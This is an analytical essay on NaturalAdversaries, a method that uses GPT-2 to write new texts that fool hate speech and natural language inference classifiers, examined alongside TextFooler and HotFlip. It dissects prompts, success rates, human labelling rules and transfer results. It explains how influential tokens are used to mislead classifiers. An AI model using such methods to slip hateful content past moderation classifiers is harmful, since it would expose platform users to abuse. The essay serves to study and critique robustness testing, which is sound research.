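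The new label affects how hard the generator's task is. An entailed hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, while a neutral one only has to be neither entailed nor contradicted by the premise. Under the instructions that Gabriel and colleagues gave their annotators, even two completely unrelated texts count as neutral, so a weak generator that goes off topic can produce a neutral hypothesis by accident.

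### Choosing the words

The same trained model can produce different texts depending on the decoding method, the rule for choosing tokens from its probabilities. For hate speech, Gabriel and colleagues used top-k decoding with k = 10. At each step, the program keeps the ten most probable tokens and draws one at random, with more probable tokens more likely to be drawn. The same prompt can therefore produce different posts on different runs.

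For natural language inference, the generator used beam search, as in HotFlip, but on partial texts instead of partial edits. At each step, it extends the ten most probable texts by one token and keeps the ten most probable results. Beam search looks for a text with a high overall probability, so it tends to produce conventional sentences. It also gives the same result every time.

Gabriel and colleagues tried values from 3 to 10 for both settings. They list the dependence on decoding as a limitation because it makes performance more variable. They generated their examples after a single training run, so they did not measure how much the results would change with another.

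### A prompt for natural language inference

The paper describes a prompt containing only the influential tokens and the label, from which the generator predicts all of S. For natural language inference, S would include both the premise and the hypothesis, but according to a note on the sample outputs, the generator writes only the hypothesis. Gabriel and colleagues published a code repository with an example showing how this works.

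The premise is a short story titled "Grey". Someone goes to a shop for a new phone, finds that the one they wanted is available, has trouble choosing between three colours and finally picks the grey model. The prompt starts with a list of twelve tokens:

br, They, bought, went, but, available, model, deliberate, wanted, >, I, decided.

The label 2, which stands for entailment, comes next, followed by the complete premise and a separator. GPT-2 continues from there, and the program keeps only the text after the last separator, which is the hypothesis.

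Eight of the twelve tokens occur in the premise. Two of these, "br" and ">", are pieces of a line-break tag. Either the classifier reacts to formatting or the attribution method scored irrelevant tokens highly, and the list alone isn't enough to tell which.

"They", "bought", "but" and "deliberate" don't occur in the premise. Attribution covers both the premise and the hypothesis, so these words presumably come from the original hypothesis, which isn't in the prompt. A new hypothesis such as "The customer had to deliberate before choosing" would follow from the premise and reuse "deliberate".

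The attack therefore works somewhat differently for the two tasks. In hate speech detection, an influential token reaches the classifier only if the generator writes it. In natural language inference, the premise stays the same, so the eight tokens from the phone story reach the classifier with every hypothesis. Any influence they have on their own remains, although their effect may depend on the hypothesis.

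The example also uses a beam size of 5 instead of the paper's 10 and adds a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. GPT-2 processes the prompt and its own output as one continuous text, so the penalty also applies to words in the premise, including the influential ones. This should reduce copying from the premise, but it also discourages reusing the influential words, which the training encouraged.

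### Why a reversed label should cause errors

The attack relies on putting influential tokens that the classifier associates with the old class into a text whose overall meaning belongs to the new class. A classifier that depends too heavily on those tokens will return the old label.

*Socially Responsible and Factual Reasoning for Equitable AI Systems* (Gabriel, 2023), a doctoral dissertation that includes the work on NaturalAdversaries, gives an example of this kind of error in ordinary text. Someone writes that they want to be able to visit a country without people looking at them as a terrorist, and Google's Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, gives the statement a 60% probability of being toxic. Gabriel attributes such errors to classifiers putting too much weight on key terms like "terrorist".

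Training data can create the same problem with the names of groups. Gabriel cites a finding that in one collection of posts, over 93% of mentions of Jewish people were in toxic posts. A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of toxicity. If the name appears on the list of influential tokens and the generator writes a harmless sentence about the group, the classifier may label that sentence as hateful.

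The linear classifier from the previous section shows when the attack works. It gives "The plot is dull" a logit of −2.5 and correctly labels it negative. Suppose the prompt contains "dull" and "plot" and asks for a positive review. The table splits the logits of three possible outputs between those two tokens and the other words.

| Generated sentence | "dull" and "plot" | Other words | Total | Classifier's label | True label |
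|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plot is never dull | −2.5 | −0.4 | −2.9 | Negative | Positive |
| A moving, wonderful plot, never dull | −2.5 | +3.6 | +1.1 | Positive | Positive |
| The plot is dull but I liked the ending | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 | Negative | Unclear |

The attack is meant to produce sentences like "The plot is never dull", which the classifier got wrong in the previous section. That sentence reads naturally and praises the film, but contains a strongly negative word.

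"A moving, wonderful plot, never dull" also praises the film and contains both tokens, but the classifier labels it correctly, so the attack fails. To follow the request, the generator added "moving" and "wonderful", which are typical of positive reviews and together outweigh "dull" and "plot".

In "The plot is dull but I liked the ending", the generator has kept the criticism and added some praise. Readers may disagree about whether this review is positive, so whether the classifier's negative label is an error depends on who judges it.

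The attack works as designed only if the new text belongs to the requested class and contains the influential tokens, and those tokens outweigh everything else in the text. Neither the training nor the decoding guarantees any of these conditions.

### Does the new text belong to the requested class?

Gabriel and colleagues had people determine the true labels of the generated texts, but they don't report how often those labels matched the requested ones. Research on other generators suggests that the match may be far from perfect.

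In *Data Augmentation Using Pre-trained Transformer Models*, Kumar, Choudhary and Cho (2020) also trained the smallest GPT-2 on texts preceded by their labels. They found that the model was poor at producing text of the requested class, so they added the first three words of a real example to each prompt. Even then, a separate classifier assigned the requested label to only 68% of generated film review sentences and 61% of generated questions, which had six possible types. For voice assistant commands, the figure was 92%. However, they trained the generator on only ten examples per class, while the NaturalAdversaries generators had far more data.

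Larger models and more elaborate methods don't always solve the problem. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) compared nine systems that generate text with a requested sentiment, using the same prompts and the same three sentiment classifiers for all. On average, the classifiers detected the requested sentiment in 93% of the best system's texts and in 50% of the worst system's, which is no better than chance. Llama 2, a general-purpose language model with 70 billion parameters, reached 91% when the prompt only described the task, but 82% when the prompt also included two examples.

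The generator in NaturalAdversaries has a harder task than writing text to match a label alone, because the reversed label comes with tokens that accompanied a different label in training. *Seen to Unseen* (2023) tested a comparable situation in dialogue, where the generator had to produce a requested emotion and type of utterance together. The paper covers CTRL, a method that puts codes for the requested attributes before the text, much as NaturalAdversaries does with its label. CTRL produced the right type of utterance 43.2% of the time for combinations of attributes that had occurred in training, and 33.5% of the time for new combinations. Its accuracy on emotion fell from 71.3% to 67.3%.

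Ordinary fine-tuning was worse than CTRL at producing the right type of utterance for familiar combinations but better for new ones, which suggests that the codes can make a generator overfit to the combinations in its training data. *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) also reports that existing methods generally did noticeably worse on new combinations.

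These experiments combined pairs of attributes, while NaturalAdversaries combines a label with a list of words, so the figures don't apply directly to it. Its conflict could be worse, because its training examples all come from texts in which the tokens led the classifier to the correct label. It could also be milder, because many influential tokens are common words that occur in both classes.

In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave several large language models the instructions that crowd workers had received for SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. They checked 300 pairs from each model by hand and agreed with the requested label for 94.3% of GPT-4's pairs, 89.7% of Llama 2's, 83.7% of Mistral 7B's and 77.0% of PaLM 2's. Entailment was the hardest label for all four, with 62% to 84% agreement. In the repository's phone-shop example, GPT-2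 is prompted for entailment. It has less than a fiftieth of Mistral 7B's parameters, but it was trained for this specific task.

The small generator can write a successful adversarial example, as one sample in the paper shows. The premise describes Kobo Town, a Canadian Caribbean music group based in Toronto, and the generator wrote the hypothesis "Kobo Town is based in Canada." The hypothesis clearly follows from the premise, but the classifier mislabeled it.

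Kumar and colleagues and Lorandi and Belz checked automatically whether generated texts belonged to the requested class, but this wouldn't be reliable for adversarial examples. If a text belongs to the requested class but fools the classifier used for the check, it will be counted as a failure of the generator. Only human labels can distinguish such a text from one that actually belongs to the wrong class.

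### Does it contain the influential tokens?

Training encourages the generator to use the tokens by rewarding copying. But the decoding methods don't require any particular token to appear, and Gabriel and colleagues don't report how many of the listed tokens appeared in the generated texts.

Lorandi and Belz also tested systems that must include four given keywords in a text, such as "microscope", "mass", "mineral" and "scientist". The systems could include at least one keyword, but did much worse when the text had to contain all four. NaturalAdversaries often supplies more than four tokens, such as the twelve in the phone-shop prompt, and some are hard to combine with the requested label.

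A generated text can leave out some of the tokens and still be useful. If a classifier's decision depends mostly on one slur, a text must contain the slur to test that weakness, but it can omit four unimportant tokens. A generator meant to produce harmless text can easily drop the slur, because that word makes harmless text difficult to write. Checking whether the highest-scoring tokens appear would therefore be more informative than averaging the number of tokens used.

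### Do the tokens outweigh the other words?

A text that belongs to the requested class and contains every listed token may still not fool the classifier, because the generator adds other words. The generator has learned what texts with the requested label usually look like, and the classifier may have learned to recognise the same features.

Proebsting and Poliak found strong signs of this kind in text from large language models. They trained BERT classifiers to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. On pairs from GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, these classifiers were right 86% to 96% of the time, compared with 72% on SNLI. For example, GPT-4 often wrote a contradiction by saying that the people in the premise were swimming in a pool, a phrase that occurred more than 10,000 times in a training set of about 134,000 pairs.

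A classifier can recognise some of these signs even if it has never processed text from the model that produced them. When Proebsting and Poliak trained BERT on SNLI's human-written hypotheses, it labelled 88% of GPT-4's hypotheses correctly but only 72% of SNLI's own. GPT-4's hypotheses contained cues that the classifier had learned from human writers. In an adversarial attack, such cues would push the classifier towards the correct answer, as "moving" and "wonderful" do in the linear example.

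The generator in NaturalAdversaries was trained on ANLI and DynaHate, whose human writers were trying to mislead classifiers. Its texts may therefore contain fewer of these helpful cues than GPT-4's. Nobody has measured this, and beam search could have the opposite effect by favouring the most typical hypothesis for the requested label.

### Errors with other causes

The classifier can mislabel an output even when the attack hasn't worked as designed. Suppose the prompt again contains "dull" and "plot" and asks for a positive review, but the generator writes "The dull plot wastes a wonderful, moving cast". People would call this review negative, so the generator hasn't followed the requested label. The linear classifier gives it a logit of −2.0 − 0.5 + 2.5 + 1.5 = +1.5 and labels it positive. The output therefore counts as a successful attack, even though "dull" and "plot" pushed the classifier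 towards the correct label.

The classifier can also make errors for reasons unrelated to the tokens or the label. The hate speech classifier was trained on tweets, while the generator imitates DynaHate's deliberately difficult entries. The classifier might make many mistakes on any text that resembles those entries, even one generated without influential tokens.

Separating these causes would require training and testing several generators on the same seed texts. One would receive the influential tokens, another the same number of tokens chosen at random from each text, and a third only the label. If the influential tokens caused more errors than the random ones, the difference would show what attribution contributes. If the label-only generator caused as many errors as the first, the method would not need its first stage to cause errors. Running the first generator without reversing the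 label would show how much the reversal matters.

Gabriel and colleagues don't report a comparison with random tokens or with no tokens, and Gabriel's dissertation doesn't add one. The contribution of the influential tokens is therefore unmeasured. *iFlip* (2026) gives some reason not to assume that they help. Its method uses a language model to revise counterfactuals repeatedly, and modifying important words was less effective at flipping labels than the other approaches. FitCF, which a later section describes, was by contrast tested without the important words.

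An easier check would be to run the attribution method again on each misclassified output. It would identify "dull", a token from the list, in "The plot is never dull", but "wonderful" and "moving", which the generator added, in "The dull plot wastes a wonderful, moving cast". Readers can't make this comparison for the published sample outputs, because they come without their token lists. The Kobo Town hypothesis may have fooled the classifier because of an influential token, but the classifier could equally have got that sentence wrong anyway.

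## Do the generated texts fool classifiers, and do people find them natural?

Gabriel and colleagues attacked one classifier for each task: a RoBERTa model trained on tweets for hate speech, and a DeBERTa model trained on MNLI, a collection of about 433,000 sentence pairs, for natural language inference. They collected 150 examples from each method. Three crowd workers labeled each example and said whether it read naturally. The team derived each example's true label from the workers' labels.

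The table gives results for the two perturbation attacks, TextFooler and HotFlip, and for the two versions of NaturalAdversaries. The ranges are rough 95% intervals, explained in the next part.

| Task | Method | Judged natural | Fooled the target classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | TextFooler | 53% (45–61) | 69% (62–76) |
| Hate speech | HotFlip | 27% (20–34) | 30% (23–37) |
| Hate speech | NaturalAdversaries, LIME | 67% (59–75) | 30% (23–37) |
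| Hate speech | NaturalAdversaries, integrated gradients | 73% (66–80) | 21% (14–28) |
| Inference | TextFooler | 57% (49–65) | 57% (49–65) |
| Inference | HotFlip | 64% (56–72) | 33% (25–41) |
| Inference | NaturalAdversaries, LIME | 73% (66–80) | 31% (24–38) |
| Inference | NaturalAdversaries, integrated gradients | 89% (84–94) | 27% (20–34) |

Both versions of NaturalAdversaries scored higher on naturalness than either perturbation attack. TextFooler fooled the classifiers about twice as often as any other method.

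The white-box version, which uses integrated gradients, had the highest naturalness and the lowest success rate on both tasks. The low success rate is surprising because this version has more access to the classifier than the LIME version does. Weak attributions could explain it. Integrated gradients with a pad baseline did badly at finding planted shortcuts in tests by Bastings and colleagues. If the method also picked unimportant tokens here, the generator could fit them more easily into a text of the opposite class, so the text would read better and the classifier would be more likely to label it correctly. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the difference in success rate may not be real.

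### Which differences could be chance?

With 150 examples, a percentage can easily be several points off. For a share p measured on n examples, a rough 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n).

For p = 0.30 and n = 150, this gives 30% plus or minus 7 points. The interval for a difference between two methods is wider, because both shares are uncertain:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

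| Comparison | Task | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness, integrated gradients over TextFooler | Hate speech | 20 | 9 to 31 |
| Naturalness, integrated gradients over HotFlip | Inference | 25 | 16 to 34 |
| Naturalness, LIME over TextFooler | Hate speech | 14 | 3 to 25 |
| Naturalness, LIME over HotFlip | Inference | 9 | −1 to 19 |
| Success, TextFooler over LIME | Hate speech | 39 | 29 to 49 |
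| Success, TextFooler over LIME | Inference | 26 | 15 to 37 |
| Success, LIME over integrated gradients | Hate speech | 9 | −1 to 19 |
| Success, LIME over integrated gradients | Inference | 4 | −6 to 14 |

Gabriel and colleagues emphasise gains of 20 and 25 points for the white-box version over the more natural of the two perturbation attacks on each task. Both gains are too large to be due to chance, as is TextFooler's lead in success. The LIME version's advantage in naturalness is less certain, because its interval on the inference task includes zero.

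The intervals for the success gap between the two versions of NaturalAdversaries also include zero. Averaged over the two tasks, the gap is 6.5 points, with an interval of −1 to 14 that still includes zero. Gabriel and colleagues would have needed about 360 examples per method for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 9 points, and about 2,000 for a gap of 4 points. HotFlip's success rates are also too close to those of either version to rank it against them.

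These intervals are probably too narrow. They treat every example as independent, although each worker may have judged many of them with the same habits. Gabriel and colleagues also removed seed texts that the classifier had already misclassified, and if they did so after drawing the 150, fewer than 150 remained. The intervals also don't cover variation between training runs, because each generator was trained only once.

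### A search against a single draw

TextFooler's lead partly reflects the fact that it searches for an edit that changes the label, while NaturalAdversaries writes one text and never checks.

For hate speech, the generator samples tokens at random, so it could write several texts from the same prompt. If each text independently had a 30% chance of fooling the classifier, at least one of three would succeed 66% of the time, close to TextFooler's 69%. But the attempts wouldn't be independent, because some prompts are bound to be harder than others. Repeated sampling also wouldn't work for the inference task, where beam search returns the same hypothesis every time.

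TextFooler's success rate can fall below the nearly 100% one might expect, either because the search fails or because the edit changes the true label along with the classifier's output. Gabriel and colleagues don't separate the two causes, but other researchers have found the second to be common in tasks with pairs of texts. For *AdvExpander* (2020), which presents a different attack, crowd workers labelled TextFooler's edits of question pairs, and their accuracy dropped to 71.5%. One of the edits changed "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer".

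Finding realistic errors requires texts that are natural and also fool the classifier. Gabriel and colleagues plot the naturalness scores of the successful hate speech examples and conclude that natural examples can be effective too, but they don't give the share of texts that meet both conditions. The table's figures put limits on that share. Of TextFooler's hate speech examples, 53% were natural and 69% fooled the classifier. Those shares add up to 122%, so at least 22% of the examples must have met both conditions. For the white-box version, at most 21% can have met both, because only 21% fooled the classifier.

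On hate speech, TextFooler produced at least as many texts per 150 that both fooled the classifier and were judged natural as the white-box version did, even though its texts were less natural on average. This assumes that the naturalness figure is the share of texts judged natural. If it is an average over individual votes, the limits on these counts are looser. If naturalness and success were unrelated, the share of texts that were both natural and successful would be 37% for TextFooler, 20% for the LIME version and 15% for the white-box version. On inference, the shares would be 32%, 23% and 24%, respectively.

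I don't think this makes TextFooler the better tool, because a generator can produce extra texts with almost no effort, and a new sentence may expose a weakness that no synonym swap would. But people have to label every text, and by these estimates they'd need to read about five or six generated posts to find one natural success, compared with fewer than three from TextFooler.

### When one vote decides the label

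All the success rates depend on the true labels. For hate speech, Gabriel and colleagues counted a text as toxic if at least one of the three workers thought it was.

There's a case for this rule, since the instructions asked workers whether a text was harmful to any reader and told them to consider people from different backgrounds. One worker may recognise a coded insult that the other two miss, and a majority vote would discard that worker's label.

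Because a text counts as toxic if any one of three workers marks it harmful, a single mistake is enough to mislabel a harmless text. Suppose each worker wrongly marks a harmless text as harmful 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the three does so is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Under a majority vote, it would be about 3%. If the classifier correctly returns "harmless" for a mislabeled text, the evaluation wrongly counts this as a successful attack.

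The reported agreement between workers gives an idea of how often this could matter. Gabriel and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.51 for hate speech and 0.52 for inference. Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the share of pairs of workers who agree on a text and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. If the workers chose "toxic" and "harmless" equally often, Pₑ is 0.5 and P comes to about 0.755. With two labels and three workers, either everyone agrees or exactly one of the three pairs does. Simple algebra then puts the unanimous texts at 63% and the split ones at 37%. If 70% of the votes were for "toxic", the split share would be about 31%.

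Under the one-vote rule, every text the raters disagreed on counts as toxic. If half of those texts had only one vote for "toxic", the rule contradicted the majority on roughly 15 to 18% of all the texts, or 23 to 28 of every 150. That share is larger than the 9-point gap in success rate between the two versions of NaturalAdversaries.

One of the two hate speech examples in the paper may be such a case. Its writer is glad that "the vaccine" is so popular but wonders whether this would be good for democracy. The text doesn't insult or threaten anyone, and it doesn't mention a protected group. A worker might have taken it as a hint at a conspiracy theory. It wouldn't count as hate speech under HateCheck's definition, and I find it hard to call it harmful even under the workers' broader one. But its true label is "toxic", so the classifier's "harmless" counts as an error. Gabriel and colleagues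 don't say how many of the three workers chose that label.

The other example is more convincing. Its writer hates the word "feminists" and hates feminists for their views on women, so a classifier that labels the text "harmless" has missed open hostility towards a group of people.

The rule can also hide errors. NaturalAdversaries is supposed to catch classifiers that flag harmless text because it contains a word like "terrorist". But such a text is labeled harmless only if all three workers agree that it is, and a sensitive word makes it more likely that one of them will disagree. The text is then labeled toxic, so the classifier's false alarm is counted as a correct prediction. The rule could therefore have raised or lowered the success rates, depending on how many examples were meant to be toxic and how many harmless. Gabriel and colleagues don't report the two groups separately.

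For inference, the paper doesn't explain how the three workers' labels were combined or what was done when all three disagreed. With three equally common classes, a kappa of 0.52 means two workers agreed about 68% of the time.

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* that adversarial datasets should consist of samples on which people do well and models don't. A post that three readers disagree about doesn't fit that description, regardless of the classifier's output. Gabriel and colleagues have released generated examples for both tasks, so other researchers could relabel them and check how many of the classifier's errors remain once the unclear cases are removed.

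### How far can a verdict of "natural" be trusted?

It's hard to tell whether 73% is a high score for naturalness, because Gabriel and colleagues give no such score for the human-written texts in DynaHate and ANLI. The workers had been told that the texts were "potentially generated by an AI system", and raters who are told this will suspect some human writing too.

Another problem with the inference scores is that workers judged the premise and hypothesis together, but the generator writes only the hypothesis. Much of what they rated was therefore human-written, which may help explain the 89%. A messy premise could also lower the score of a good hypothesis. In one printed example, the premise introduces someone called "Srolark" and then refers to him as Clark.

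Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, included human-written texts for comparison. They ran nine word-level attacks, including TextFooler, on classifiers of film and business reviews and showed the edited reviews to 378 adults. In the main part of the survey, each participant read five edited reviews and five unedited ones, none longer than 50 words. They labelled each review positive or negative, rated how clear its meaning was, and judged whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

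| | Untouched reviews | All nine attacks | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants suspected a computer | 21.4% | 60.3% | 61.5% | 50.6% |
| Participants gave the correct label | 88.8% | 71.9% | 85.9% | 55.4% |

Readers suspected that about one in five unaltered reviews was not written by a human, so a method whose texts are judged "human-written" 79% of the time does as well as human writers. The tasks and questions differ too much to assume the same rate for the hate speech posts, but if it did hold there, the white-box version's 73% would be close to the highest score we could expect.

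Participants found reviews altered by BAE, an attack that uses BERT to suggest replacement words, less suspicious than TextFooler's, but they labelled them correctly only slightly more often than chance. A replacement word can fit a sentence perfectly and still reverse its meaning. For example, *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows BAE changing "this silly film" to "this wonderful film". Gabriel and colleagues avoid mistaking such edits for successes because their workers also labelled every text.

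Participants suspected a computer in 86.8% of the edited reviews they rated "not clear", compared with 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". A generator that writes coherent sentences therefore has an advantage over an attack that replaces words one by one. Replacing words naturally is difficult even for people. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found that word-level adversarial examples made by humans read no more naturally than those from the best algorithms.

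Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that, surprisingly, participants seemed more suspicious of texts without grammatical errors (73.0%) than of texts with them (44.6%). I suspect that the answers got reversed. The survey asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the 44.6% belongs to texts that respected the rules, then bad grammar does make people suspicious, as one would expect. Swapping "yes" and "no" would also reconcile two other sets of answers. When participants compared edited reviews with the originals, they reported new errors most often for an attack called BERTAttack (55.4%) and least often for one called CLARE (16.4%). Yet the figures for errors in single reviews are lowest for BERTAttack (23.7%) and highest for CLARE (53.8%).

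Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a scale. Crowd workers rated 3,015 film review sentences, some untouched and some edited by one of four attacks. They gave a 1 if they were very confident that a person had written the text without computer alteration, and a 5 if they were very confident that a computer had altered it.

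The average scores were surprisingly close, at 2.05 for untouched sentences, 2.24 for TextFooler's and 2.68 for BAE's. The difference between TextFooler's sentences and the untouched ones was not quite statistically significant. Raters gave a 4 or 5 to only 21% of TextFooler's sentences, compared with 17% of the untouched ones.

Tonni and colleagues suggest reconciling this with the earlier survey by treating every score above 1 as suspicion. By that count, their raters suspected 71% of the edited sentences, not far from the 60% that Dyrmishi and colleagues found. But they also suspected 61% of the untouched sentences, compared with 21% in the earlier survey. The gap between edited and untouched text is therefore 10 points in Tonni's study and 39 in Dyrmishi's, so moving the cut-off doesn't remove the disagreement. The two studies also rank TextFooler and BAE in opposite orders, for reasons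 that Tonni and colleagues couldn't identify.

Individual raters also disagreed. Tonni and colleagues collected three ratings for each of 315 of the sentences, and all three matched for only 43. They measured disagreement by how far ratings fell from the middle one, on a scale from 0 to 1.33, and the average was 0.61. Three native English speakers outside the crowd-work platform disagreed slightly more, at 0.65, so carelessness among crowd workers probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

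The survey's wording also affected the ratings. When Tonni and colleagues told raters in a smaller survey that most of the sentences had been altered, the average suspicion score rose from 2.35 to 2.60. Raters still found the unaltered sentences least suspicious and BAE's most suspicious.

Several studies have asked people to judge TextFooler's texts. Jin and colleagues found their grammar close to that of the originals, and *Elephant in the Room* (2020) reports slightly better fluency than the originals in one setting. Morris and colleagues' judges could often identify the edits, and Gabriel and colleagues' workers judged just over half of the texts natural. The raters answered different questions about different texts, so the results can't be combined into one estimate of how natural TextFooler's texts are.

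A naturalness score is therefore most useful for comparing methods within one experiment, where the same people answer the same question. The 20-point and 25-point gains are such comparisons, but the 73% and 89% mean much less on their own. Neither Dyrmishi and colleagues nor Tonni and colleagues tested texts that a generator wrote from scratch, and people may react differently to a dull but fluent sentence than to one with a single strange word.

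### Perplexity and language models as judges

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers often estimate fluency automatically. The most common measure is perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a language model:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log P(w(i) | w(1), …, w(i−1)) ).

Here n is the number of tokens and P is the probability the model gave to each one. The expression inside exp is the same average that the generator minimises in training. In the previous section, "The plot is dull" had a loss of 1.90, so its perplexity is about 6.7. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

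A lower score doesn't always mean more natural text, though. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025), a study of prompts that draw toxic answers from language models, treats a score close to that of human-written text as the sign of fluency. A very low score can indicate poor text, because human writing tends to be a little surprising. A sentence repeated ten times, for example, is very predictable but unnatural.

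Perplexity would be an especially poor measure of how natural NaturalAdversaries' texts are. Beam search already favours text to which GPT-2 assigns high probability, so scoring the output with GPT-2 would be biased in the generator's favour. Perplexity would also penalise human-written posts full of slang and misspellings.

An edited text can stay close to its original and still look strange, so measures that compare the two don't help either. Tonni and colleagues tested eleven such measures and found correlations with human suspicion between −0.14 and 0.02.

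A newer option is to ask a large language model to rate the text, which can work well on ordinary text. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), people gave 100 answers an average fluency rating of 4.39 and a model gave them 4.34, with a correlation of 0.86. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports adequate agreement on fluency between a model and the researchers, who rated 1,200 texts without knowing where each came from. They agreed less on whether a text followed its instruction, because the model was often more generous.

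Agreement of this kind is easier to reach when some texts are good and others are plainly broken. Adversarial texts are harder to judge because they may differ from human writing by only one word. Tonni and colleagues had GPT-4 rate their sentences from 1 to 5 and found that it was better at detecting alterations than at predicting how suspicious people would be. It gave a 4 to an unaltered sentence because of the phrase "yawning with admiration", and a 1 to a TextFooler edit that replaced "hypnotic" with "melodious". Its scores were still useful when combined with other information. Their best predictor reached a moderate correlation of 0.52 with human ratings, though disagreement among the raters limits how high the correlation could go.

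GPT-4 did better when it only had to choose the most natural of three texts, which doesn't require an accurate score for each one. Wang and colleagues used another large language model to suggest synonyms for an attack, then asked two people and GPT-4 which of three attacks had produced the most natural version of each text. The people and GPT-4 both preferred their attack in more than half of the cases, although two people are a small panel.

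A model judge would be an even riskier source of true labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with human labels on a related task, deciding whether an attack has made a chatbot produce harmful content. The judges were only slightly better than chance on average, and they made the attacks look much more successful than they were. One reason is that attacks can produce distorted text unlike anything the judges were trained to recognise. A judge asked whether a post is hateful might also depend on the same words as the classifier under attack, in which case both would make the same mistake and the evaluation would miss it.

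### Reading naturally and turning up in use

Gabriel and colleagues describe their examples as failures that "could plausibly occur during in-the-wild deployment". The ratings support a weaker claim, because the workers judged how a text reads, not how often anyone would send it to a classifier.

A rater could reasonably judge both of the following generated hypotheses natural, though a user seems more likely to write the second. For a passage about a man whose preacher holds up a poisonous snake, the generator wrote "Clark is named after a preacher". The sentence is good English, but the passage gives no reason to wonder about Clark's name, and it's hard to think of a user who would ask a system to check the claim. The other hypothesis states that people with disabilities are generally brave, and its premise is advice on asking about someone's disability. Someone might well write that, and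 a system that took the advice to support or contradict it would have made a mistake worth knowing about.

The training data widens the gap with ordinary use. The generator learned to write from DynaHate and ANLI, which contain texts that people wrote to trick a classifier. These texts fit the workers' definition of natural because humans wrote them, but everyday traffic on a platform contains far fewer texts carefully written to deceive a classifier.

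A generator would also get lower naturalness ratings for accurately imitating the disguised spelling in real abusive posts. To find out how common a failure is, researchers would have to search a platform's posts for similar texts and measure how often the classifier gets those wrong. Gabriel and colleagues didn't do this, so their results can't show how many of a deployed classifier's errors are like the generated examples.

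## Do the failures carry over to other classifiers and domains?

Researchers learn more from a failure that several classifiers share than from a quirk of one. "Transfer" can mean different things, though. Suppose the review "The plot is never dull" misleads a film review classifier because it gives too much weight to "dull". The same sentence might also mislead a classifier with a different architecture trained on the same reviews, or one trained on other data, such as restaurant reviews. Or the same weakness might appear with different text in another domain, so that a classifier of kitchen product reviews mislabels "This knife is never dull".

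Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. Two classifiers trained on the same reviews could have learned the same shortcut from them, whatever their architectures, but a classifier trained on different data may never have had the chance to learn it.

### The second classifiers in NaturalAdversaries

Gabriel and colleagues also tested their examples on a second classifier for each task, which they hadn't used to produce the examples. Both were BERT models. The hate speech classifier was trained on HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, and the inference classifier on QNLI. The RoBERTa and DeBERTa targets were trained on other data, so architecture and training data changed together, and their effects can't be separated in these results.

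| Task | Method | Fooled the target | Fooled the second classifier | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | TextFooler | 69% | 59% | −10 |
| Hate speech | HotFlip | 30% | 55% | +25 |
| Hate speech | NaturalAdversaries, LIME | 30% | 55% | +25 |
| Hate speech | NaturalAdversaries, integrated gradients | 21% | 36% | +15 |
| Inference | TextFooler | 57% | 46% | −11 |
| Inference | HotFlip | 33% | 38% | +5 |
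| Inference | NaturalAdversaries, LIME | 31% | 43% | +12 |
| Inference | NaturalAdversaries, integrated gradients | 27% | 42% | +15 |

Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the LIME version generalises well to other classifiers, and highlight its 5-point lead over HotFlip on inference. With 150 examples per method, the 95% interval for that lead runs from −6 to 16 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

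More surprisingly, every method except TextFooler did better against the classifier it wasn't aimed at. Attacks usually work less well on another classifier because they overfit to the weaknesses of the one they were built on.

The totals also don't show whether the same texts fooled both the target and BERT, which matters most in a test of transfer. For the LIME version on hate speech, 30% of texts fooled the target and 55% fooled BERT. Even if every text that fooled the target also fooled BERT, BERT failed on another 25% that the target labelled correctly. It is also possible that no text fooled both, since the two rates add up to less than 100%. TextFooler is the only method whose totals guarantee an overlap. Its rates on hate speech add up to 128%, so at least 28% of its texts fooled both classifiers. On inference, the guaranteed overlap is only 3%.

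### A weak second classifier would produce similar numbers

BERT may have been bad at this kind of text, since a model trained on ordinary posts might mislabel many of DynaHate's deliberately difficult entries even unedited. The filter for seed texts that were already adversarial presumably removed only those that the target misclassified. If so, the target's error rate on the unedited seeds was zero, while BERT's is unknown.

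The results are hard to interpret without BERT's error rate on unaltered DynaHate posts, which Gabriel and colleagues don't report. If BERT mislabels 50% of those posts, the edits explain about 5 points of HotFlip's 55%, but if it mislabels 20%, they explain about 35. NaturalAdversaries' texts have no unedited version, so the nearest comparison would be human-written DynaHate posts that the same workers had labelled under the same one-vote rule.

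HotFlip's result makes the weak-classifier explanation more plausible. HotFlip chose its words using the target's gradients, so its edits should work best on the target, yet they fooled BERT nearly twice as often as the target. The LIME version, which writes new text by a different process, reached the same 55% on BERT. A property of BERT would explain both results.

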